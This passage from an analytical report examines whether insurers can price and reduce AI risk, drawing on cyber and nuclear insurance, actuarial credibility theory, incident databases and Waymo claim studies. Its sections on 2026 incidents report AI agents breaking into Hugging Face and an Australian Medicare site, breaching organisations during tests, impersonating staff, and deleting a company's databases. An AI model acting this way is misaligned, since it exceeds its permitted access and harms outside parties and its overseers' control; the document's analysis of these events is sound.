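Trout's main reply to the sceptics is that insurers have priced cyber risk well overall. In 2017 two destructive programs spread around the world. WannaCry caused about $60 million in insured losses, and NotPetya caused about $3 billion. American cyber insurers still had a loss ratio of 32.4% that year, lower than in previous years, and premiums stayed stable until 2019. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world, causing insured losses of between $400 million and $1.5 billion. Early reports suggested that this didn't raise premiums much either.

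The low loss ratio on cyber policies is weak evidence that insurers had priced NotPetya well, because other kinds of policy largely paid for the attack. For $3 billion of claims to fit within a 32.4% loss ratio, insurers would have needed at least $9.3 billion in cyber premiums that year, several times what American insurers collected. Much of the loss must therefore have fallen outside cyber policies. The drug company Merck, for example, made its $1.4 billion claim under its property insurance. By Trout's own standard, a ratio below 40% also suggests that cyber insurers were charging too much.

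He has better evidence from the insurers that write the largest and most complicated cyber policies. Between 2015 and 2017, only the worst 5% of them had loss ratios above 100%, and even the hardest hit usually recovered within a year or two. Together with the recovery after 2021, this makes a good case that insurers can price ordinary cyber losses.

Insurers' good years are weaker evidence of how they would fare in a catastrophe. A 2023 estimate put the insured American losses from a once-in-250-years event at $30 billion. Any ten-year period has a 96% chance of passing without such an event, so ten good years don't show that insurers had set aside enough money for one. Trout acknowledges that insurers also protect their profits with low limits for catastrophes and many exclusions, including some for state-sponsored attacks. In 2020 hackers got into many organisations through SolarWinds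 software. The attack alarmed national security officials but hardly affected cyber insurers' results, because most of the losses were uninsured.

Still, Trout and his opponents can both be right, because they are mostly measuring different things. Aggregate pricing succeeds if total premiums cover total claims and leave a profit. Firm-level pricing succeeds if each company's premium reflects its own risk, so a company pays less when it becomes safer. The insurer with 1,000 customers did very well on aggregate pricing, but its premiums gave a careless company no reason to change. Schwarcz and Wolff accept that pricing by revenue and industry may be enough to keep insurers solvent, and Trout accepts that healthy loss ratios are little evidence of whether each customer pays the right price.

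They still disagree about whether insurers can do enough without firm-level pricing. Trout's point that even crude premiums restrain risky activity probably matters little in cyber insurance. If each of the 1,000 companies has revenue of $100 million, a $60,000 premium is 0.06% of its sales, and no sensible manager would turn away customers to reduce it. His stronger argument is that insurers can refuse to cover a company until it adopts a particular protection. This can work even when the insurer doesn't know how much the protection should lower the premium, as long as it knows which protection to require and can check that the company has installed it.

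Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, call cyber insurance a thriving business worth $16.6 billion in the United States alone, and expect AI insurance to develop similarly. Abraham, writing with Schwarcz, also doubts that insurance usually reduces harm. These views are compatible because an insurance market can grow without reducing harm.

### Making companies report attacks

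Both sides want companies to disclose more. Schwarcz and Wolff think the government wasted about twenty years by waiting for insurers to collect the data. Trout says laws requiring companies to reveal breaches have already pushed insurers and their customers towards preventing harm, because harm is now harder to hide.

The main American attempt to go further is the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which became law in March 2022. Under rules proposed in 2024, companies in 16 sectors would have to report serious attacks to the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, within 72 hours, and any ransom payment within 24 hours. CISA estimated that the rules would cover about 316,000 organisations, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). Companies would also have to keep records of each reported attack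 for two years, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US* (2026). That might leave their lawyers less freedom to limit what is written down.

CISA has been slow to finish its rule on reporting cyberattacks. Hunton's *CISA Plans to Finalize Cyber Incident Reporting Regulations in September 2026* (2026) reports that the agency missed its legal deadline of October 2025 and then its own target of May 2026. It missed the September target too, and sent the final rule to the White House for review on 1 October. The rule was still under review on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) predicts that it will take effect in early 2027. Until then, most companies can choose whether to tell CISA about an attack, although Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* notes that defence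 contractors and listed companies already have separate reporting duties.

Insurers will learn from the new reports only if CISA shares what it finds. Even then, the reports will cover only companies that suffered an attack. If 80% of those companies used multi-factor authentication, an insurer couldn't tell whether the authentication had failed or whether nearly every company used it. The insurer would also need to know how many companies that escaped attack used it. An insurer could get that information from its own customers, but only if it had checked their answers.

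## Can insurers reduce a danger that almost never produces a claim?

Cyber insurers had plenty of attacks to learn from but kept poor records of them, whereas nuclear insurers have hardly any accidents to record. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 is the only serious accident at an American reactor that has led to liability claims. If insurers have made nuclear plants safer anyway, they don't strictly need frequent losses to reduce a danger.

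The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires reactor owners to carry liability insurance and caps what they can owe after an accident. They all buy this insurance from American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), a pool whose member companies each take a share of every policy. Insurers started the pool in 1956 because the risk was too big for any of them alone. It offered $60 million of cover per policy, four times the most any other American industry could get, according to *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021). ANI's own experts helped to prepare that report for the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). ANI's limit per policy is now $500 million.

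The NRC describes ANI as the only pool that writes nuclear liability insurance, so a reactor owner has no laxer pool to switch to. A cyber insurer that insists on inspections, by contrast, can lose customers to a rival that requires only a short questionnaire.

### Setting a premium without past claims

ANI's underwriters can't calculate premiums from past losses, so they rely mainly on judgment. They consider a reactor's type, use, power and containment (the structure meant to hold radioactive material in), as well as the number of people and amount of property nearby. Size and location usually matter most. They also compare each plant's operating history with that of the other insured plants and adjust its premium accordingly. ANI's engineers inspect the plants and set an Engineering Rating Factor, which can add a surcharge.

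Trout reports that this factor correlates with the NRC's findings and with a usually private safety index from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), an industry body. This suggests that ANI can tell well-run plants from badly run ones, which cyber insurers struggled to do with their customers. But ANI's underwriters already consider a plant's regulatory record, so some of the correlation may exist because they read the NRC's reports.

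The premium is also too small to change owners' behavior much. In 2019 the owner of a single reactor paid an average of $987,000 for the maximum cover. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that sells electricity at $40 a megawatt-hour takes in $960,000 a day, so doubling the premium would cost its owner about one more day's sales a year. ANI also holds roughly 75% of each premium in reserve for ten years and then refunds part of it. In 2018 it returned 92% of the reserve premiums from 2008. The refund depends on the whole industry's claims, so an owner who improves one plant shares the benefit with every other owner.

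ANI probably has more influence when it decides whether to insure a plant at all. Seth Breitmaier, an engineering director at ANI, said on *The Atomic Effect* (2026), a podcast by the insurance broker WTW, that ANI does not approve new policies automatically. Its review of a previously contaminated site can take months, and unresolved hazards can put cover in doubt. Since an owner can't legally run a commercial reactor without financial protection, even a delay is expensive.

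### What the inspectors look for

Breitmaier said that inspections aim to make claims less likely and to make sure ANI can defend itself against them. His engineers check how a plant monitors its groundwater and radiation releases, handles waste, and measures workers' exposure. They also look at fire protection and emergency planning, but much of what they check has more to do with everyday claims than with a meltdown.

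This makes sense given the claims ANI receives, most of which come from workers, or from neighbours who blame an illness or damage on routine releases within the legal limits. By the end of 2018, ANI had spent about $371 million investigating and defending claims from 243 incidents, nearly two and a half times what it had paid in compensation, according to Arceneaux and colleagues.

In cyber insurance, the need to defend lawsuits encouraged companies to write less down. In nuclear power, it seems to encourage plants to keep more records, because a plant with forty years of careful measurements can show that its releases stayed within the limits. Those measurements would also help the plant catch a real leak early, but they do much less to prevent a meltdown.

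### Insurers, other owners and the regulator

ANI's liability policies cover harm to the public. Owners insure their own plants through a mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which has a panel of nuclear engineers to help prevent losses. If NEIL runs short of money, it can charge each member ten times that member's annual premium, though it has never done so, according to the rating agency AM Best. Members therefore have a reason to care how carefully the others operate, as the New England mill owners did.

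Trout (2024) notes in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* that NEIL also requires its members to join INPO. Reactor owners founded INPO after Three Mile Island. It sends teams, including engineers from other member companies, to inspect plants and spread good practice. When one utility ignored its warnings, INPO passed them to the company's board and to the NRC, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

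Insurance gives owners some reason to accept this peer review. If an accident's damages exceed ANI's coverage, every owner can owe up to $165.9 million per reactor, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). Reddy argues in a short essay on nuclear insurance that INPO emerged partly because owners knew someone else's negligence could cost them money. But they also knew that another accident could turn the public against all of them and bring tougher regulation, so they might well have created INPO without any insurance.

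The NRC inspects the same plants and can shut them down. American Nuclear Insurers' *Engineering for Safety* describes ANI's inspections as a supplement to those of the NRC and INPO. The response to the 2011 meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan illustrates how the work was divided. The NRC ordered American plants to obtain and protect extra pumps and generators, and to install better gauges in their spent-fuel pools. ANI followed events closely but did not change its premiums or reserves.

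These influences are hard to separate further because every commercial plant had an insurer, a regulator and, after 1979, INPO. *Insurance and the public–private management of risk at US commercial nuclear power* (Gudgel, 2023) describes the system as a partnership between government, insurers and power companies, which seems about right. The insurers probably deserve some credit, especially for NEIL's support of INPO, but there is no evidence that they could have kept the plants safe without the NRC.

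### Estimating accidents from smaller failures

A causal risk model can estimate the chance of an accident without data on past accidents by combining the chances of smaller failures that do happen. The US government's Reactor Safety Study did this for nuclear power in 1975, and Chatham House (2019) identifies it as a landmark in the history of nuclear insurance.

In a simplified example of the method, a plant loses power from the grid once every 20 years. It has two backup generators, and each fails to start once in every 50 attempts. If the two fail independently, both will fail once in 2,500 attempts, so the plant will lose all power about once every 50,000 years. Engineers can estimate this rate without waiting for a total power loss, because they can test the generators as often as they like.

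Insurers therefore don't need frequent accidents to learn from if engineers can observe many smaller failures and know how they combine. Nuclear engineers had failure records for pumps, valves and generators, and they understood the physics of how a loss of cooling leads to a meltdown. Reactor designs also changed slowly enough for old records to stay useful.

Insurers may not use these calculations much. Trout (2024) cites nuclear underwriting as an example of causal risk modelling, but Arceneaux and colleagues mostly describe judgment guided by a few features of each plant. Those features are causally relevant, since an accident near a city would harm more people than one in a desert. ANI can use them to judge which of two plants is riskier, but not to estimate how likely either is to melt down.

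AI developers can also observe many small failures, because they can run a model through the same simulated task thousands of times, which nobody can do with a meltdown. But they don't know how the failures combine. If a model ignores a safety instruction in one test out of 50, an insurer can't calculate a yearly chance of disaster from that rate alone. It would also need to know what else has to go wrong, and whether a second model checking the first would make the same mistake.

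The other advantages are missing too. Reddy points out that frontier AI systems change quickly, fail in poorly understood ways, and have no record of catastrophes to check an estimate against. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, adds that AI systems behave differently in different settings, and that some harms appear only once the systems are in use. An insurer would struggle to know whether last year's test results still applied to this year's model, or to a new use of the old one.

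### Dangers that insurers left out

A causal risk model can also be badly wrong if it leaves out a cause. Suppose the plant with two generators has a one in 1,000 chance each year of a flood that cuts off the grid and disables both generators. Its chance of losing all power is then about one in 980 a year, roughly fifty times the original estimate, even though the figures for the grid and the generators were correct. At Fukushima, a tsunami flooded backup generators in much this way. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) cites research that found Japan's system of nuclear governance had encouraged people to overlook uncomfortable knowledge.

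Trout similarly argues that insurers price a catastrophic danger competently once they have identified it, even if they are unsure how likely it is, and fail badly when they haven't considered it. His main example of success is nuclear accidents, and his clearest example of failure is terrorism.

Before September 2001, American insurers usually included terrorism in ordinary commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks of 11 September cost them $32.5 billion. Many insurers quickly excluded terrorism or raised their prices. Chicago's O'Hare Airport paid more than 275 times as much for each dollar of cover. Several companies also left ANI's pool because its policies cover terrorist attacks on nuclear plants. ANI can still offer that cover only because the government reinsures it.

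Life insurers had already planned for epidemics and coped fairly well with the 2020 pandemic. Insurers that covered business interruption, the income a company loses when it can't operate, took heavy losses because they had not foreseen long lockdowns. Many thought their policies excluded pandemics, but lost in court.

The pandemic is good evidence for Trout's view because the same event hit both groups, and only the life insurers had planned for it. They may also have been lucky, because Covid killed mostly older people, who tend to have less life insurance than working parents.

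Terrorism is a harder case for Trout. Terrorists had bombed the World Trade Center in 1993, and Trout himself notes that American insurers had reacted little to earlier attacks costing hundreds of millions of dollars. They knew about terrorism but had not put a price on a much larger attack. Researchers have published long lists of ways that AI could cause a catastrophe, but an insurer that has read them could still be as unprepared as insurers were in 2001.

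### What nuclear insurers' profits prove

Trout thinks insurers priced nuclear accidents well, partly because the business has been profitable. ANI's members also pass less of the risk to other insurers, keeping 66% of it in 2019, up from 31% in 1998.

He also cites a 1981 study that used premiums to infer how often insurers expected a reactor core to suffer serious damage. The result was about once in 400 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year), whereas the government's 1975 study had estimated once in 20,000. A 1992 review of actual events found that the insurers' estimate was closer.

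But insurers also charge for expenses, profit and uncertainty, so they may have expected fewer accidents than their premiums implied. Three Mile Island, which happened two years before the study, may also have influenced them. Since then, American reactors have run for roughly 4,000 reactor-years without another accident of that kind. The table shows how likely that record would be if the true risk had stayed the same throughout.

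| True risk of core damage | Accidents expected in 4,000 reactor-years | Chance of having none |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 400 reactor-years | 10 | Less than 0.01% |
| Once in 5,000 reactor-years | 0.8 | 45% |
| Once in 20,000 reactor-years | 0.2 | 82% |

The old estimate was almost certainly too high for this later period, perhaps because the plants had become safer. But either of the lower risks could easily have produced the same record, even though one is four times the other. An insurer could have made a profit in either case without knowing which risk was the real one.

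ANI's policy limit makes its profits even weaker evidence about the worst accidents. The pool pays at most $500 million whether an accident costs the public $1 billion or $100 billion, so it can price its policies without knowing which is more likely. ANI also saves nothing by preventing damage beyond that limit.

Trout acknowledges that ANI's cover has not grown since 1957 after inflation. In 2019 dollars, the limit fell from $546 million in 1957 to $450 million in 2019. After six decades of profit, insurers were still willing to cover only about the first half-billion dollars of a nuclear accident.

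## Are AI losses frequent and visible enough to learn from?

Nuclear insurers can manage with almost no claims partly because engineers keep records of the smaller failures that lead to an accident. Nobody has a comparable model of how AI systems fail, so insurers mostly have to count losses to price AI risks or learn which precautions work. Actuaries, the statisticians who work for insurers, have a standard way to calculate how many losses they need.

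### How many claims does an insurer need?

As with the mill fires, chance distorts a claim rate less as the number of claims grows. A rate based on 100 independent claims is typically off by about 10%, and one based on 10,000 by about 1%.

Actuaries often give a claim rate "full credibility" once it has a 90% chance of lying within 5% of the true rate. Atkinson (2019), in *Credibility Methods Applied to Life, Health, and Pensions*, derives the number of claims this takes. In a bell curve, 90% of outcomes lie within 1.645 standard deviations of the average. The standard deviation here is the square root of the expected number of claims, n, so the insurer needs

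1.645 × √n = 0.05 × n

which gives n = (1.645 ÷ 0.05)², or about 1,082 claims.

An insurer with fewer than 1,082 claims can take a weighted average of its own claim rate and an older or broader one. The weight on its own rate is the square root of (its claims ÷ 1,082), so an insurer with 270 claims gives its own rate a weight of about one half. If 4% of that insurer's customers made a claim last year and the industry average is 2%, it would use 3%. Atkinson warns that the older rate may come from risks unlike the ones the insurer is pricing. For a new AI product, there may be no suitable older rate.

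The figure of 1,082 accounts only for variation in how often claims arrive. If claim sizes vary too, the insurer must multiply it by 1 + c², according to the textbook chapter *Experience Rating Using Credibility Theory*. Here c is the standard deviation of claim sizes divided by their average. In an example from the Casualty Actuarial Society (2011), c is 1.5, so the insurer needs about 3,517 claims. The California Code of Regulations' *Credibility Adjustment* sets the standard for home and car insurance at 3,000.

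Hartford counted 170 boiler explosions across the United States in 1880. At that rate, it would have needed almost six and a half years to reach the standard of 1,082 events. For an event expected once in fifty years, reaching that standard would take about 54,000 years.

An insurer can often work with less precision, and it needs only about 68 claims to get within 20% of the true rate. Testing whether a precaution works can also take fewer claims than full credibility does, if the precaution cuts risk a lot. Suppose half of an insurer's customers adopt a precaution that halves their risk, and they otherwise resemble the rest. With about 70 claims, the insurer would have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference using a standard statistical test. If the precaution cut risk by only 10%, the insurer would need about 2,800 claims for the same chance.

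### What can an insurer learn from no claims?

If each of n trials has a chance p of causing a loss, the chance of no losses is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is about 3/n, that chance is about 5%. An insurer that sees no losses in n trials can be 95% confident that the true loss rate is below roughly 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

Suppose 1,000 customers run AI agents for a year without a catastrophic loss. (An agent is an AI system that can take actions, such as running programs or sending files.) The insurer can then be fairly confident that the risk is below 0.3% per customer per year. If each policy has a $10 million limit, the expected loss per policy could be anything from almost nothing to $30,000 a year, which is too wide a range to set a price.

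The rule also assumes the trials are independent. If one faulty model could harm all 1,000 customers at once, a year without losses is closer to one trial than to 1,000. Showing that the yearly chance of such a disaster is below 5% would take about sixty years without one, and ChatGPT has been available to the public for only about four.

### Which AI losses are common, and who notices them?

The kinds of loss that worry AI insurers differ greatly in how often they happen and in who finds out.

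| Loss | How often it happens | Who finds out |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers from chatbots | Constantly, and most cost little | The user, if anyone |
| Fraud using AI | Very often | The victim, who may not know that AI was involved |
| Copyright infringement | Fairly few lawsuits, some for very large sums | Anyone who reads the court filings |
| Defamation | Few lawsuits | The person defamed, if someone passes on the false claim |
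| Self-harm after chatbot use | A small share of users, but a growing number of lawsuits | Families who find the conversations |
| Agents deleting data | Unknown | The business affected, which can keep quiet |
| Agents breaking into outside systems | A small number of known cases | Sometimes only the developer |
| Catastrophe | None so far | Everyone |

An insurer could learn most easily from the losses at the top of the table, but frequent losses don't always produce frequent claims. If a shop's chatbot promises a customer a $40 refund by mistake, the shop will probably pay it without filing a claim. Even a larger error may cost less than the deductible.

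AI-enabled fraud causes losses big enough to claim for. The FBI recorded $893 million of reported American losses from it last year, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026). But the losses vary enormously in size. A man in Indore, India, lost about $2,000 to a caller who used AI to copy a relative's voice, while the engineering firm Arup lost $25.6 million after criminals faked a video call with its staff. Because of this variation, an insurer would need far more than 1,082 fraud claims to estimate the average cost within 5%.

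Agents can also destroy data without anyone attacking them. In April 2026 a coding agent at PocketOS, a software company, deleted the company's production databases and their backups in nine seconds. The newest surviving copy was three months old. Outsiders know about the loss because the founder disclosed it, and another founder could have kept it private.

Schwarcz and Wolff point out that even the victim may not know that AI was involved in a loss. If a criminal uses AI to find a software flaw and write a program to exploit it, the company and its insurer may see only an ordinary cyberattack. Insurers also pay for some AI losses under policies that never mention AI. The broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of the AI risk that insurers cover is "silent" in this way, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. If claims staff record such a loss only as a professional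 error or a data breach, the insurer won't count it as an AI claim.

### What do the incident counts leave out?

The best-known public count is the AI Incident Database, a non-profit collection that is built mostly from news reports and numbers each incident. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026), by the database's editor, reported 148 new incidents between May and July 2026, ending with number 1,618. An earlier roundup, for August to October 2025, began at number 1,153 (Atherton, 2025), so the database added 466 incidents from August 2025 to July 2026. By mid-November 2026 it had reached number 1,828.

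If all these incidents were one kind of loss, an insurer would reach the standard of 1,082 in a little over two years. But the 148 incidents included 27 scams and impersonations, 25 political influence operations, 18 failures of robots, vehicles and other physical systems, and only 11 cases involving agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse. At 11 a quarter, that last group would take almost 25 years to reach the standard, and it also mixes several kinds of loss.

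Atherton warns readers not to treat the categories as measures of how often each harm happens. For example, the 148 include a cluster from Kosovo because he searched its local news for earlier cases. Some of the events date back to 2020. The database also doesn't record exposure, such as how many companies used a product without trouble, which an insurer needs to turn a count into a rate.

The AI Incident Database appears to miss many errors. The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public list of court cases in which someone relied on material that AI had invented, such as a judgment that doesn't exist. The list includes only errors that somebody caught, but in early 2026 it was growing by five or six cases a day, or about 500 every three months. The database added 19 incidents between May and July in a category that covers false court citations as well as similar errors in journalism and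 government papers.

The OECD, an international organisation of mostly rich countries, keeps a broader count by automatically monitoring the news. It lists about 17,600 AI incidents and hazards. A hazard is an event that could have caused harm but did not, so the total isn't comparable with a count of losses. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a third source, which uses language models to sort reports from the AI Incident Database. It may make trends easier to see, but it isn't an independent count.

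Booth (2026) wrote in TIME that reported AI incidents rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the first ten months of 2025 had already passed the total for 2024. Many more people now use AI, so the rise doesn't show that each use is becoming more dangerous. The OECD found that incidents had fallen as a share of all AI news, though that share depends as much on what journalists cover as on safety.

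Lawsuits are closer to what a liability insurer pays for. They rose almost tenfold between 2021 and 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine. That count includes many suits that will fail, and it leaves out victims who never sue and disputes settled privately before a case is filed. An insurer's claims files would include some of those settlements, but other insurers can't see those files.

### Why do old claims lose their value?

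An insurer can wait to collect the 1,082 claims needed for full credibility only if the old claims still describe the current risk. Boilers changed slowly enough that Hartford could learn from explosions several years old. AI models change faster. Epoch AI, a research organisation, ranks them on an index of their capabilities, and the lead changed about every seven weeks between early 2024 and mid-2026. An insurer with 200 similar AI claims a year would need more than five years to collect enough, and the lead would change about forty times in that period if models kept improving at the same pace.

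If the insurer used only the past year's claims instead, it would give its own experience a weight of 43%. With 20 claims a year, the weight would be 14%, so its price would depend mostly on whatever older rate it could find.

The problem is somewhat smaller than the changes described in the lead suggest, since many businesses keep using an older model for months or years. Some kinds of failure also persist from one model to the next. Language models were inventing court cases in 2023 and still do, so an insurer that covers law firms can probably learn something useful from three-year-old claims about false citations.

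But businesses have also changed how they use the models. In 2023 a typical company might have used a chatbot to answer customers' questions. By 2026 the same company might have given an agent the password to its database, so a mistake could delete records as well as annoy customers. Car insurers can measure changes such as rising repair costs and adjust old claims for them. An insurer covering AI may not know whether a better model will make fewer mistakes, or whether people will trust it with more important work and suffer bigger losses when it fails.

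### How long did the 2026 intrusions stay hidden?

In 2026, AI agents entered external computer systems without permission several times. The dates show how long it can take for anyone outside an AI company to hear about such an event.

The best-known case was an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Agents that OpenAI was testing broke into its systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI worked out four days later that its own agents were probably responsible. The research group METR later investigated what the agents had done since 26 June, including the activity that led up to the attack (METR, 2026).

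The Australian case took much longer to come to light. On 18 June, American time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got past the restrictions on a statistics website for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, and read files that were not public. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that OpenAI had documented the event by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent runs. OpenAI emailed the responsible agency on 10 September, 84 days after the intrusion (Tom's Hardware, *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*). The agency checked that inbox once a day and did not confirm the flaw until 15 September.

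Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Australian systems had not detected the intrusion. Australia might still not know about it if OpenAI had not searched its old records and disclosed what it found.

Other agents reached outside systems during safety tests, some of them run by specialist companies. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April. An incident in a test that Irregular ran on OpenAI's models became public in early August, and CyberScoop dates it to 29 July. In late October, agents in a Trajectory Labs test tried to exploit Epoch AI's website and impersonated its staff.

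| Incident | When it happened | When it became public | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July 2026 | 16 July 2026 | Less than a week |
| Irregular's test of OpenAI models | 29 July 2026 | Early August 2026 | A week |
| Trajectory Labs' test | Late October 2026 | Mid-November 2026 | Three weeks |
| Anthropic's tests | From April 2026 | 30 July 2026 | At least three months for the earliest |
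| Medicare portal | 18 June 2026 | 23 September 2026 | Fourteen weeks |

The true delays are probably longer than these, because the table includes only incidents that have already been disclosed. Any 2026 intrusion that will stay hidden for a year is missing. OpenAI waited about eleven months to disclose that a model had uploaded a file to the internet in October 2025 so that it could cite the file as a source, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. The newspaper also reports that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI disclosed incidents months late.

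Liability insurers already set money aside for accidents that have happened but that nobody has reported yet. They estimate how much they need from how late claims usually arrive. Five known intrusions are very little data for such an estimate, and insurers would also need to know how many intrusions never become known.

OpenAI has since promised to report faster. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on 16 September, announced a voluntary system for disclosing cases in which the company's models act against their instructions or safety limits. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within twelve, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. OpenAI set no fixed deadline for complicated cases. Tom's Hardware notes that these include cases affecting an outside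 party, although OpenAI says it will publish an initial notice as soon as possible. Cases affecting outside parties matter most to a liability insurer, because only those parties can make a liability claim.

### Can near misses stand in for losses?

Aviation has few crashes to learn from, so it collects near misses. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential system where American pilots can report their own mistakes. A pilot who accidentally breaks a rule and reports it promptly can usually avoid a penalty. Investigators can then learn about hazards such as a confusing runway sign before they contribute to a crash.

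Several of the 2026 intrusions were near misses in this sense. OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had seen any Australian patient's records. In another case, Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that its engineers had invented a company for models to attack in a simulation, without realising that the name matched a real internet domain. The test environment also had internet access, so in a few runs the models tried to break into the real company. An insurer can learn from this without 1,082 claims, and can require testing companies to check every invented name and to cut off internet access unless the test needs it.

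Near misses are much less useful for setting a price, because the insurer must know how many occur for each loss. In 1931 H. W. Heinrich of the Travelers insurance company proposed that for every serious workplace injury there were 29 minor ones and 300 accidents with no injury. Later researchers doubted that one ratio fits every kind of accident. Nobody has even a rough ratio for AI agents, and counting near misses more precisely would not provide one. If insurers learned of 1,200 near misses a year, they should expect four serious losses a year if there is one for every 300 near misses, but only one every 25 years if there is one for every 30,000.

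AI companies also have less reason than pilots to report their mistakes. A report can become evidence in a lawsuit, which is why lawyers try to limit what companies write down after a cyberattack. Insurance could make this worse. Hindustan Times reported that David Sacks, a member of a White House task force on AI, suggested an insurer might deny cover to a company's directors because of a safety problem that staff had reported internally. He meant this to help enforce a voluntary safety agreement. But if executives expect to lose their cover because of internal reports, they will want fewer of them, and the insurer will learn less.

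For disasters with no near misses to count, insurers can work from imagined events. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) propose copying a yearly exercise in which the US Treasury describes a terrorist attack and asks insurers what they would have to pay. Most insurers in the terrorism programme have had to take part since 2017. The 2026 scenario combined a plane crash into Virginia data centres with a cyberattack on a large cloud company. An earlier scenario, an attack on nuclear plants, produced estimated losses of more than $240 billion. Insurers could use an AI version to estimate how much they might owe under policies they have already sold, including those that neither mention nor exclude AI. They still wouldn't know how likely the event is, so they would have no claim rate from which to calculate a premium.

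### What must AI companies report?

Since January 2026, a California law, SB 53, has required frontier AI developers to report certain incidents. A developer must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The term covers catastrophic harm, deaths or injuries that result from losing control of a model or from someone stealing or tampering with its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape its controls.

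Few losses that insurers pay for would meet this definition. The deletion of PocketOS's databases would not, and the Medicare intrusion probably would not, since it injured nobody and caused nothing close to a catastrophe. The deadline also starts at discovery, so the law does little about the eight weeks that passed before OpenAI documented the Medicare intrusion.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and gives frontier developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. It creates an oversight office within the state's Department of Financial Services, which also supervises insurers. That might help the state turn the reports into something insurers can use, but the law doesn't give insurers a right to read them.

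The European Union's AI Act already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and major disruption of essential services. Companies that supply AI for "high-risk" uses, such as hiring and medical devices, will also have to report serious incidents, usually within 15 days. The EU has postponed the high-risk rules until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

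Schwarcz and Wolff welcomed California's law because incident reports could build the kind of data that cyber insurers long lacked. But California exempts individual reports from its public-records law and will publish only an anonymous yearly summary, starting in 2027. European authorities must also protect confidential business information. A summary might show that developers reported four incidents, but an underwriter would also need to know which safeguards failed and how many similar systems ran without trouble.

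An insurer could instead require its customers to send it a copy of anything they report. That would help with the few companies that train frontier models, but much less with the thousands of deployers, the businesses that build those models into their own products, because California and New York require reports only from frontier developers. Deployers suffer many of the ordinary, repeated losses that an insurer could count and learn from.

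## What do insurance claims show about automated driving?

Driverless taxis are probably the AI product whose losses insurers can count most easily. Cars crash often, people usually know when a car has hit them, and insurers can compare the claims with decades of records on human drivers. The best evidence comes from two studies of liability claims against Waymo's cars, published by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re. Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, carries passengers in cars with nobody in the driver's seat.

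### Eleven claims in 25 million miles

Both studies count claims from people who say Waymo owes them money for damage or injury. The human benchmark comes from claims against private car owners in the zip codes where Waymo operates. Swiss Re divided the number of those claims by an estimate of how far the owners drove to get claims per million miles.

The 2023 study covered 3.8 million driverless miles. Waymo had 0.78 property-damage claims per million miles, against 3.26 for human drivers, and no injury claims. Insurance Journal (2023) reported these results as reductions of 76% and 100%. The 100% figure is based on very little driving. Human drivers would have had about four injury claims over that distance, so cars as safe as human drivers would have had a 2% chance of having none.

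The 2024 study covered 25.3 million miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, with a human benchmark based on more than 500,000 claims over 200 billion miles. The counts and percentage reductions below come from Waymo's *New Swiss Re study* (2024). The 95% ranges are a standard calculation from those counts, which accounts for chance variation in the number of Waymo's claims but treats the human rate as exact.

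| | Property damage | Bodily injury |
|---|---|---|
| Claims against Waymo | 9 | 2 |
| Claims expected from human drivers | 78 | 26 |
| Reduction | 88% | 92% |
| 95% range for the reduction | 78% to 95% | 72% to 99% |
| Reduction compared with newer cars | 86% | 90% |

The newer human-driven cars were 2018 to 2021 models with safety features such as automatic emergency braking, so older cars in the human benchmark explain little of Waymo's advantage.

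The gap between Waymo's claim rate and the human rate is so large that eleven claims are enough to show Waymo's is well below, but they are far too few to estimate Waymo's rate precisely. Under the actuaries' standard of 1,082 claims for full credibility, an insurer would give a rate based on nine property-damage claims a weight of only 9%. If such claims kept arriving at the same pace, Waymo would need about 3 billion miles to reach full credibility. The request for more data from NAMIC, an insurance trade association, is therefore reasonable. *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* (Washington, 2026) reports that NAMIC wants credible figures on the frequency, severity, causes and repair costs of crashes before insurers price automated miles differently from human ones.

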